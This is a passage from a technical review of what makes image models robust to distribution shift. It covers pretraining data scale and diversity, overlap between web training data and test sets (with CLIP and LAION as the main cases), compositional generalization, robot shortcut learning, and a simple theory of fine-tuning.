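Pretraining on 25,000 images already helped, though that is less than a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set. Most surprisingly, pretraining on animals gave slightly higher scores on both tests but stayed on the same trend line as pretraining on objects, even though iWildCam contains only animals. Animals in the backgrounds of the object images are an unlikely explanation, since only about 1% of ImageNet's validation images have both animal and object labels.

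Pretraining on 150,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion worked as well as pretraining on photographs, but at 1.2 million the generated images did slightly worse. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that the generated images stop adding much variety, because the objects in them tend to sit in the center of an uncluttered picture.

*On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) also held the number of ImageNet pretraining images fixed, and reports that performance on later tasks was best with a balance between the number of classes and the number of images per class. This need not conflict with the null result on classes, because Ramanujan and colleagues measured robustness rather than performance. A better balance can raise both reference and shifted accuracy while leaving the model on the same line relating the two.

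### Why this need not contradict the CLIP results

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that quantity matters most and image diversity hardly at all. What Fang and colleagues found for CLIP seems to be the opposite because the two groups studied different questions.

CLIP models are most clearly robust when used zero-shot, but every model in the table above was fine-tuned on the same wildlife photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam, including one trained on 15 million image-text pairs from YFCC, one trained on 15 million from LAION, and OpenAI's models, trained on 400 million. All of them fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet. Without fine-tuning, CLIP models trained on YFCC differ clearly from those trained on LAION in their robustness on sketches, so either fine-tuning erased that difference or the difference never mattered for wildlife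 cameras.

This result also limits the claim about quantity. If a model trained on 400 million pairs falls on the same line as one trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the benefit of more data has leveled off by then, at least on this task. Quantity mattered in a range that starts at a few thousand images, far below the size of web collections.

Quantity moved the line here but not in the mixing experiments. A model with no pretraining falls on the lower line and one with plenty falls on the upper line, so some amount of pretraining must move a model between them. A fine-tuned model can be thought of as trained on a mixture of two data sets, where more pretraining increases the share of the more useful one. None of these studies tested this analogy with the mixing results.

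Which properties of the data matter most also depends on the distribution shift, even within one study. On the satellite images of FMoW, pretraining did not lift fine-tuned models to a higher line. The same was true for most pairs of styles in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Ramanujan and colleagues found one clear exception, models fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, and repeated two of their experiments there. Merging ImageNet's labels into 232 broader classes, which had removed little of the benefit of pretraining on iWildCam, removed nearly all of it here. Increasing the pretraining set from 25,000 to 150,000 images made little difference, and all of these models were far less robust than those pretrained on the full ImageNet.

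Finally, the study varied diversity only inside curated collections. A version of ImageNet with four breeds of dog instead of twelve still shows dogs indoors and outdoors, near and far, in sun and shade. Every version also consists overwhelmingly of photographs, so the experiment can't show what happens when a training set gains or loses a whole style, such as drawings, and the web collections differed most on drawings. (The best ratio of photographs to renditions is a question for the experiments on test-set overlap.) The fractals were the only images that didn't look natural, and they did lower robustness.

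### Variety of combinations

Small controlled experiments give stronger evidence that variety of combinations matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch on simple images with two labeled properties, such as color and shape. The training set included only some combinations of the two properties, and the test used the rest. For example, a network might train on red squares and blue circles, then have to name the color and shape of a red circle.

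When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one training pair, quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy on unseen pairs 60 to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This is a harsh test, because each color always appears with the same shape in training, so the images don't show which of the two a label refers to. Training on more pairs removed the ambiguity. When training covered less than a tenth of all pairs, networks did no better than chance on the rest. They reached 60 to 80% accuracy when it covered between a quarter and three quarters of the pairs, and over 90% on most data sets when it covered more. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately picked the best version of each network by its test score.

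They also proved that two pairs per value are enough to learn a classifier that works on all the others if the network represents every image as the sum of one vector for its color and another for its shape, and these vectors are sufficiently independent. But networks trained from scratch came close to this additive structure only after seeing most of the pairs.

Pretraining helped but did not remove the need for varied training data. Classifiers trained on frozen features from pretrained CLIP and DINO models beat the network trained from scratch, but they also improved as the data used to train them covered more pairs.

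*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same pattern in image generators. With the total number of images fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000, covering more combinations helped more than adding more images of each.

A fixed budget can also hide the benefits of diversity if training is short. In an experiment in *Facts in Stats* (2025), language models trained on highly diverse text at first recalled facts less accurately than those trained on less diverse text, but overtook them as training continued.

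### When pooling data creates shortcuts

In robotics, a large data set can contain many tasks and settings but few combinations of them. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from many separate collections. Each collection tends to have its own rooms, camera angles and tasks, so a robot model can infer the task from the background instead of using its instructions.

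Their measure of the danger is the normalized mutual information between something that matters, such as the task, and something that should not, such as the camera angle. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. For two equally large collections that share no tasks and no camera angles, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy (the variety, in bits) of tasks and of angles inside each collection. If each collection has a single task and a single angle, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the measure falls to one third.

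Xing and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on demonstrations with one object from one camera angle and another object from a second angle. When they swapped the angles, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials, often doing the task paired with that angle in training. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both angles, success on the swapped pairs rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, although the new data did not contain those pairs.

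In simulation, they also found that raising the number of camera angles from 2 to 10, with a separate angle for each task, cut success under shift to zero. Pooling collections can therefore fail by diluting the most useful source, as with CLIP, or by teaching the model to recognize which source an input came from.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that using different people to demonstrate a task can confuse the model, because they perform the same action at different speeds. It also reports that a wider range of tasks helped more than extra demonstrations of each task.

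### Tasks and kitchens in RoboCasa365

Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, built a simulator in which a robot arm on a mobile base does household jobs in thousands of different kitchens. They pretrained a robot model on human demonstrations of either 50 or 300 tasks, fine-tuned it on 50 target tasks, and measured how often it succeeded. With 50 demonstrations per target task for fine-tuning, the results in percent were:

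| Target tasks | No pretraining | 50 tasks | 300 tasks | 300 tasks plus synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 38.7 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Multi-step, in both pretraining sets | 11.0 | 26.2 | 28.7 | 25.4 |
| Multi-step, new to the model | 11.2 | 23.8 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| Average | 21.0 | 34.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |

The wider set of tasks helped most where the target tasks were new. With ten times as much fine-tuning data, its average advantage shrank to 2.5 points. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because each task came with 100 demonstrations, so the wider set had six times as many in total. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) held the total amount of data fixed in an experiment on models that answer questions about images. Training on 20 billion tokens of the task and 80 billion of other material beat training on 100 billion of the task alone. That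 experiment measured performance on the task, without a distribution shift.

The best evidence in RoboCasa365 that more data is not enough by itself comes from the synthetic data. Adding synthetic demonstrations, with four times as many hours as the human ones, lowered average success. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the generated demonstrations. The synthetic data may also have diluted the multi-step demonstrations, since they covered only single-skill tasks. Success on single-skill tasks stayed the same, and the largest drop was on new multi-step tasks.

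A smaller experiment varied the number of pretraining kitchens and tested the model in ten kitchens it had never seen, which is a real distribution shift. Without fine-tuning, success was 29.6% after pretraining in 5 kitchens, 39.6% after 25 and 44.7% after 2,500. The first 20 extra kitchens raised success about twice as much as the next 2,475. Each success rate comes from roughly 500 trials, 30 per task, so chance could account for part of the second gain.

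### Training conditions in simulated driving

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied the conditions in which a simulated car learned to drive. A small network steered the car using frozen features from BLIP-2, a pretrained image-text model. The network trained on rural summer days, then on rural days and nights, and then on those two plus city days. The table gives success rates in percent.

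| Test condition | Rural day | + rural night | + city day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural summer day (in training) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| City, summer day | 60.6 | 70.1 | in training |
| City, summer day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Rural fall day | 96.6 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Rural spring day, with animals | 99.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Rural winter day, snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

Adding rural night driving to the training data raised success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the model had still never trained in a city. Success in other conditions fell by a few points at most. The gain is hard to interpret because the same change slightly lowered success in the city in the rain. The model trained only on rural daytime driving also did better in the rainy city than in the dry one, so the routes tested may matter as much as the named conditions. Each test used 100 drives of under seven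 seconds, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Mallak and Maalouf also report that more recordings improved the robustness of a network without pretrained features by 11.8 points, but this compares 5 spring recordings with 14 summer ones. With summer recordings in both cases, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A single fall recording gave 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for 5 spring recordings.

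## Overlap between web-scale training data and the test sets

ImageNet-Sketch is a hard test for a model trained on ImageNet, which contains very few sketches, but LAION contains millions of them. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images. Web images might help because they are varied or because they include the same kinds of images as the test sets, and neither that study nor the experiments on diversity separated these explanations.

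Training data can overlap with a test in several ways. Suppose a test image is a sketch of a dog:

- Sample contamination: the training data include that sketch, or a near copy such as a crop of it.
- Domain contamination: the training data include other sketches, for example of cats.
- Concept frequency: the training data include some number of images of dogs, in whatever style.

If a model has memorized a test sketch of a dog, classifying it correctly is no evidence of robustness. If it has trained on cat sketches and dog photographs, it still has to combine the two to recognize a dog sketch, but the style is familiar. Concept frequency, or how often dogs appear in the training data, is a looser kind of overlap, since a zero-shot model has to learn about dogs from that data. The question in that case is how many images it needs.

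### Removing near copies

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first counted the test images that had near duplicates in the training data. They measured image similarity as the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings, which is high when two images share both content and style. Of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1,553 (3.1%) had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while 18 had one in ImageNet's training set. No ObjectNet image had a near duplicate in either training set. Even if CLIP classified all 1,553 sketches correctly through memorization alone, this would add only 3 percentage points to its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

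Looser resemblance might matter more. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when the most similar LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and 69% when LAION held a near duplicate. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because a typical, clearly drawn dog is both easy to recognize and likely to have look-alikes on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore intervened on the training data:

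1. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M from which they had removed duplicates and very similar images. They added ImageNet's training images, each with a caption made from its class name.
2. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and recorded its similarity, s(t).
3. They deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t was greater than s(t), and repeated this for all test images.
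4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

If the closest ImageNet image to a dog sketch has a similarity of 0.6, for instance, every LAION image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 is removed, whether it is a copy or just another good sketch of a dog. No test image then has a closer neighbor in the pruned collection than in ImageNet. They pruned LAION separately for each of six test sets and once for all six together. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent for some of these models.

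| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate from the trend line for ImageNet models that one with CLIP's reference accuracy, 68.3%, would score about 14% on sketches. CLIP's effective robustness on this test therefore fell from about 36 points to about 31, so training images closer to the test images than ImageNet's accounted for roughly 15% of it. The result doesn't depend on the exact estimate, since a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet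 reached only 27.6% on sketches despite a much higher reference accuracy of 77.2%.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images can't be the main explanation for CLIP's results. That holds for near copies, but their pruning equalized only the distance from each test image to its closest training image, not the number of training images at about that distance. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned collection still had 8.9 million images with a similarity of at least 90% of the pruning limit, against 131,000 in ImageNet. The pruning kept sketches of cats that were not too close to any test image, along with many sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves asked whether CLIP could learn to recognize sketched dogs from sketched cats and photographed dogs.

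The similarity measure also came from a CLIP model, which may miss some resemblances. Recomputing the distances from ImageNet to each test set with a larger CLIP model gave similar results (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93), but this check would not reveal resemblances that both models miss.

In a side experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues reversed the pruning, removing the half of LAION-200M least similar to the six test sets and training on the remaining 100 million images. Average accuracy over the six sets was 50.7%, the same as with the full 200 million. A model trained on 100 million images chosen without reference to the tests averaged 43.7%. However, discarding the dissimilar images often lowered accuracy on two sets of digit images, which look nothing like ImageNet.

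### Removing a whole style

Removing every sketch from the training data, and not just those similar to test images, requires deciding what counts as a sketch. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered that boundary too vague to draw, citing tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs. A year later, much of the same group drew a boundary for renditions as a whole.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labeled 19,000 random LAION images by texture. Images were natural if they kept fine-grained texture, renditions if their texture was flat or simplified, and ambiguous if they had elements of both or neither. One annotator labeled all the images. Two more relabeled 3,000 of them, and the majority agreed with the original label on 93%. The researchers then used the labels to train classifiers, which they applied to all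 of LAION-200M.

They wanted clean collections, even if that meant losing images, so they set each classifier's threshold high enough that 98% of the images it accepted in validation were correct. At these thresholds, the classifiers found only 44% of the natural images and 41% of the renditions among held-out test images. With both classifiers at this strict setting, 28.4% of LAION-200M counted as natural, 7.9% as renditions, and 63.7% as ambiguous. At the classifiers' ordinary thresholds, the shares were 60.7%, 13.9% and 25.4%. The true share of renditions is probably closer to 13.9%, since the strict setting misses so many of them.

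The classifiers also made it possible to check the earlier experiment. At least 6.4% of the images in the collection pruned for all six test sets, about 12 million, were still renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. The pruning had removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the strict classifier could identify, so the model trained on that collection had never been tested on an unfamiliar style.

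Mayilvahanan and colleagues built LAION-Natural, 57 million images that the strict classifier accepted as natural, and LAION-Rendition, 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets. At ordinary thresholds, almost 10% of ImageNet-R, which is meant to contain renditions, counted as natural images. They then trained CLIP models of the same design on 57 million images each and averaged their percentage accuracy over five cleaned photograph tests and seven cleaned rendition tests.

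| Training data (57 million images) | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half that of a model trained on the random sample. Accuracy on photographs rose slightly, whereas it would have fallen if filtering had simply produced a poorer collection. Putting renditions back restored the lost accuracy. The proportional loss was about the same at every size Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried, from 4 million to 57 million images, with the model trained only on photographs reaching around 0.4 times the random sample's accuracy on most of the rendition tests.

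On plots of effective robustness, the CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural lay much closer to ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that generalization from one domain fell to levels similar to those of ImageNet models. This is strong evidence that most of CLIP's advantage on renditions comes from renditions in its training data. Shi and colleagues' analysis with two reference sets also supports this conclusion.

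The finding makes Fang and colleagues' conclusion more specific. CLIP's robustness on renditions still comes from its training data, but it comes from the data covering the test's style. Someone who expects a pretrained model to handle a new shift should therefore ask whether the web contains many examples of it.

The same experiment had a different result for other shifts. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions make no visible contribution to robustness on these test sets, so it must come from something else in the web's photographs. That could be variety in general, but it could equally be another case of domain contamination, this time by photographs with odd angles and cluttered backgrounds, which the filter was not meant to remove.

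CLIP did transfer some of what it learned from photographs to renditions. The rendition tests have between 200 and 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score well under 1%, far below CLIP's 17.8%. In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions to photograph collections of several fixed sizes. The more photographs a model was trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models evidently learn features from photographs that also work on drawings, though they learn them much more efficiently from renditions.

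Together, the two studies suggest that CLIP doesn't need close look-alikes of the test images if it has trained on many other images in the same style, but performs badly if that style is missing. This would be consistent with CLIP learning what dogs look like mainly from photographs, and what sketches look like from sketches of many subjects. The studies don't prove this, because the 2023 pruning left many dog sketches in the training data, and neither study trained a model on sketches of everything except dogs.

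The design of the 2024 study limits how far its result generalizes. It covers only one pair of domains, natural images and renditions, chosen partly because people can tell them apart. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other domains to behave similarly but didn't test any. Their filter also removed more than half of the natural images in LAION and all the ambiguous ones. They expect images that combine natural and rendered elements to help considerably, and a photograph of a mural or of a sculpture among real objects may be the sort of image that links a rendition to the real thing. If so, the photographs-only model had fewer chances to learn that link than a model that merely lacked pure renditions.

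They also did not control which objects appeared in each collection. Some objects in the rendition tests may be rarer in web photographs than in web drawings, in which case part of the drop would come from concept frequency rather than style. The collection of 57 million images is also small by current standards. The ratio was steady from 4 million images upward, which is a reason to expect the same at larger scale, but this is an extrapolation.

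### How many renditions to mix in

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used their separate collections of renditions and photographs to test which mixture works best at a fixed total size. Their discussion puts the best ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the accompanying plot puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. The published accuracy figures don't show which range is correct, because the most rendition-heavy mixture with exact scores (16 million renditions to 41 million photographs) has a ratio of only about 1:2.6.

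On either version, the best mixture has a higher proportion of renditions than the web-scraped LAION-200M, which has roughly one for every four photographs under both the strict and ordinary thresholds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave photograph tests and rendition tests equal weight when scoring the mixtures, so a model that will mostly receive photographs should train on fewer renditions.

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing different web sources mostly averaged their strengths. Here, too, the effective robustness of mixtures lay between that of the pure collections, but replacing 13 million photographs with renditions gained 23 points on renditions and lost only 0.7 on photographs. A team that knows its model will be used on drawings can therefore gain a good deal of robustness with little loss on photographs, provided it can find drawings to train on.

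### Distortions that the web lacks

One can also build a test from images that the web is unlikely to contain, instead of removing a style from the training data. Synthetic distortions once served this purpose. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression errors to ImageNet photographs, but all of these distortions are common online. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions and applies them, each at five strengths, to ImageNet validation images in 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, for a total of more than 130,000 images.

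The evaluation covered 58 models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a darkened room and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%. The best model differs from row to row.

| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
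| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with small pictures of similar color | 28.0 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent line segments | 18.8 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitch | Displaces parts of the image and shifts its color channels | 20.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4 | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
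| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches of other images | 7.0 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best human scores on the six distortions averaged 55.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that accept images, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model on distorted images.

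The models' lead comes entirely from the three distortions that cover the object or change its brightness. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, the best models and the best people perform equally well. Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify heavily covered images from the bits of background still visible, which works in a test built from ordinary photographs, where boats tend to be on water. Models and people agreed only partly on which images they got wrong, which supports this suspicion. Their agreement was between about 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means failing on exactly the same images.

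Whether these scores show robustness beyond the training data depends on how unfamiliar the distortions are. Li and colleagues give some evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. Under a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, computed on a CLIP model's features, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. Models that had nearly stopped improving on ImageNet-C also differed widely in performance on LAION-C. But the web presumably has some examples of LAION-C's glitch and mosaic distortions, since both effects are established forms of digital art and the glitch code drew on a publicly available program for making such images.

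LAION-C also shows how much the network can matter when the training data offer little direct help. Among CLIP models trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a small vision transformer averaged 36.4% accuracy on LAION-C and a huge one 57.3%, although they scored 85.4% and 88.6% on undistorted ImageNet images. The two models differ in image resolution as well as size, and Li and colleagues did not compute effective robustness, so the gap can't be attributed to one cause.

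To check that the distorted images could be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the huge model on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. In effect, they deliberately contaminated the training data with the test domains, and the gains were of the same order as those from adding renditions to LAION-Natural.

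Stronger models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. Later work has used the distortions for other purposes, such as testing methods that adapt a model to new images while it is in use (*Back to Source*, 2026).

### Concept frequency

A zero-shot model's pretraining data may contain many examples of the things it classifies. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns in captions, and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets. They searched the captions for the concept's name, ran an image-tagging model on the images, and counted only the image-caption pairs in which both matched.

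They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. With f for the number of matching pairs,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(f)

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in images buys the same b points. Going from 100 pictures of eggnog to 1,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 pictures of dogs to a million. The pattern appeared in classification, in matching images to captions and in the quality ratings of generated pictures, for every pretraining set that they tested.

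Frequent concepts are also more likely to have near copies of test images in the data, which alone might have produced the straight-line pattern. Udandarao and colleagues therefore used the 2023 study's method to remove the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to the test sets, then retrained. Accuracy fell substantially, but the pattern remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million generated images with generated captions, whose mix of concepts differs from the web's.

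The study is observational in that it did not vary the number of images of a single concept while holding the rest of the data fixed. Rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, is less common in web photographs than a dog and easier to confuse with its relatives. The slope b therefore probably reflects both the benefit of more examples and the difficulty of the rare classes.

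Udandarao and colleagues found a long tail in every collection, with more than two thirds of the concepts almost absent relative to its size. The same concepts tended to be rare in different collections. Across four of them, the correlations between concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections came from different places and used different filters. So mixing web sources will do little for concepts that are rare everywhere online. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of these rare concepts and ran 40 CLIP models on its 130,000 images. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

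Word frequency may matter in much newer models too. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports a correlation between how often an emotion's name appears in written text and how well the vision-language models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognize that emotion on a test set with equal numbers of examples per emotion. The word counts come from general text, not the models' training data, so this is less direct evidence than Udandarao and colleagues'.

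These results are less directly relevant to robustness than they may seem. More dog images should help a model with both photographs and sketches of dogs, so they won't necessarily raise its effective robustness. Counts of dog images that ignore style also don't show how many dog sketches a model needs.

### Combinations that the training data lack

A sketch of a dog combines an object with a style, and no dataset can include every such combination. It is therefore crucial whether CLIP can combine parts it learned separately, and two studies from 2025 reach rather different conclusions.

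Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched two sets of captioned photographs for images whose objects each appeared in a given model's training data, but never all together. Between 17% and 44% of the captions qualified, depending on the training set. The researchers then measured how often the correct image was among the model's top ten choices for a caption.

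CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. What predicted success was the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts,

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

so a rare object drags down the whole combination. One object with a million images and another with 100 give an average of 10,000, where the ordinary average would be about 500,000. Wiedemer and colleagues draw the practical lesson that collectors should balance how often each object appears, and need not try to cover every pair.

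Combinations mattered much more in the results of Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They measured how often two words appear in the same caption compared with what their separate frequencies would predict:

PMI(c₁, c₂) = log( p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) · p(c₂)) )

Suppose "broom" appears in one caption in 1,000 and "kitchen" in one in 100. If the words were unrelated, one caption in 100,000 would have both. If one in 10,000 has both, the ratio is 10 and PMI is positive. If only one in a million does, the ratio is 0.1 and PMI is negative. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps the measure from simply reflecting how rare each word is.

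Qu and Xie used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the ImageNet object. They scored each pair by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together in the training data than chance would predict. Accuracy averaged over groups of pictures with similar PMI correlated strongly with PMI (r = 0.97). Accuracy was 14 points lower, a relative drop of 30%, on the 5% of pictures with the least usual pairs than on the 5% with the most usual. This gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, at 14.8 points in the smallest model compared and 13.4 in the largest. Pasting a small picture of an object unlikely to appear with the main one onto a real ImageNet photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to 10 points.

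The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Retrieval counts as correct if the right picture is among ten candidates, and a model can succeed by finding images that contain each object. Naming one object out of 1,000 classes is stricter, and the second object interferes. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, in which even new combinations are plausible, whereas many of Qu and Xie's pairs are deliberately odd, and an image generator may draw odd pairs less recognizably. Even so, CLIP kept about 70% of its accuracy on the least usual pairs. It can recombine familiar objects, but it loses more accuracy when the task is stricter.

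Training on unusual combinations nearly closed the gap only when the test images resembled the training images. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on other such photographs from 10 points to 1, but on the generated images it worked little better than fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

Neither study covers the dog sketch. Wiedemer and colleagues expect that combinations of a shape and a texture, or an object and a background, may follow the same rule as pairs of objects. They couldn't test styles because they count with a tagging model that recognizes tangible objects, and nobody has a comparably reliable count of how many dog images on the web are drawings.

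## Why pretraining can help outside the fine-tuning data: the theory

A model pretrained on web images and then fine-tuned only on photographs often recognizes sketches better than a model trained only on those photographs. A theory of this has to explain why fine-tuning preserves part of what the model learned in pretraining and why varied pretraining data should make that part useful, but few accounts explain both.

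### What the fine-tuning data leave undecided

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, worked out when the starting weights matter in logistic regression, a model simple enough for an exact answer. The model gives an input x the score w · x, where w is a list of weights, and gives the positive class the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)). With labels y of +1 or −1, training minimizes

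L(w) = Σ ln(1 + e^(−y w·x))

over the reference data by gradient descent. It starts from weights w_init that are either random or the result of pretraining. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- All reference inputs lie in a subspace W_ref that has fewer dimensions than the input space. This stands for variation that the reference data lack, such as night-time lighting in a set of daytime photographs.
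- The loss has a minimum. It has none if some w classifies every reference example correctly, because larger weights then always lower the loss a little further.

Gradient descent with a suitable step size then ends at

ŵ = w*_ref + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W_ref)

where w*_ref lies in W_ref and depends only on the reference data. The proof is short:

1. The gradient of the loss is −Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)). Each term is a reference input multiplied by a number, so the whole gradient lies in W_ref.
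2. Every training step therefore moves w only within W_ref. The part of w_init orthogonal to W_ref never changes.
3. That orthogonal part has no effect on the loss, since its product with every reference input is zero. Training inside W_ref takes the same path whatever the orthogonal part is.
4. Within W_ref the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), so it has a single lowest point, w*_ref, and gradient descent reaches it from any start.

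Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the second is 0 throughout the reference data. The first is always 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label 88% of the time. The best first weight is then ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2, so w*_ref = (2, 0). Now suppose a test input from the positive class is (1, 2).

| Starting second weight | Final weights | Score of reference input (1, 0) | Score of test input (1, 2) | Probability given to the correct class |
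|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 5 | 99% |
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| −1.5 | (2, −1.5) | 2 | −1 | 27% |

The three models agree on every possible reference input, so testing on reference data cannot distinguish them. Their behavior on the new input depends entirely on their initialization.

The theorem also implies that pretraining can help only with out-of-support shifts, where something new appears in the inputs. If 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the setting helps to predict the animal, so the model that minimizes the loss gives it some weight. When the pattern reverses, the inputs are still of familiar kinds (an in-support shift), and pretraining can't change the model's predictions. Experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues with real networks largely agree with the theorem.

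This theory covers the initialization but not the pretraining data, and it implies that fine-tuning preserves harmful starting weights as well as helpful ones. To account for the pretraining data, we can apply the same theorem to pretraining. If pretraining is also logistic regression on the same labels, it can adjust weights only in directions in which its own data vary. If the second coordinate had been 0 in the pretraining data too, the second weight would have kept its random starting value. Pretraining data therefore need variation that the fine-tuning data lack, which fits the finding that CLIP models trained only on photographs do poorly on renditions.

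Several features of real training break the proof. If the second coordinate varied even slightly, fine-tuning would slowly change the second weight, and the benefit of a good start would depend on stopping early. If the classes were perfectly separable, the weights inside W_ref would keep growing and the fixed part would matter less and less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately and shrinks all weights a little at each step. Rescaled steps can leave W_ref, and the shrinking gradually erases the orthogonal part, which no gradient restores. Deep networks also change their features during fine-tuning, whereas the inputs of a logistic regression stay fixed.

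### Coverage of inputs and tasks

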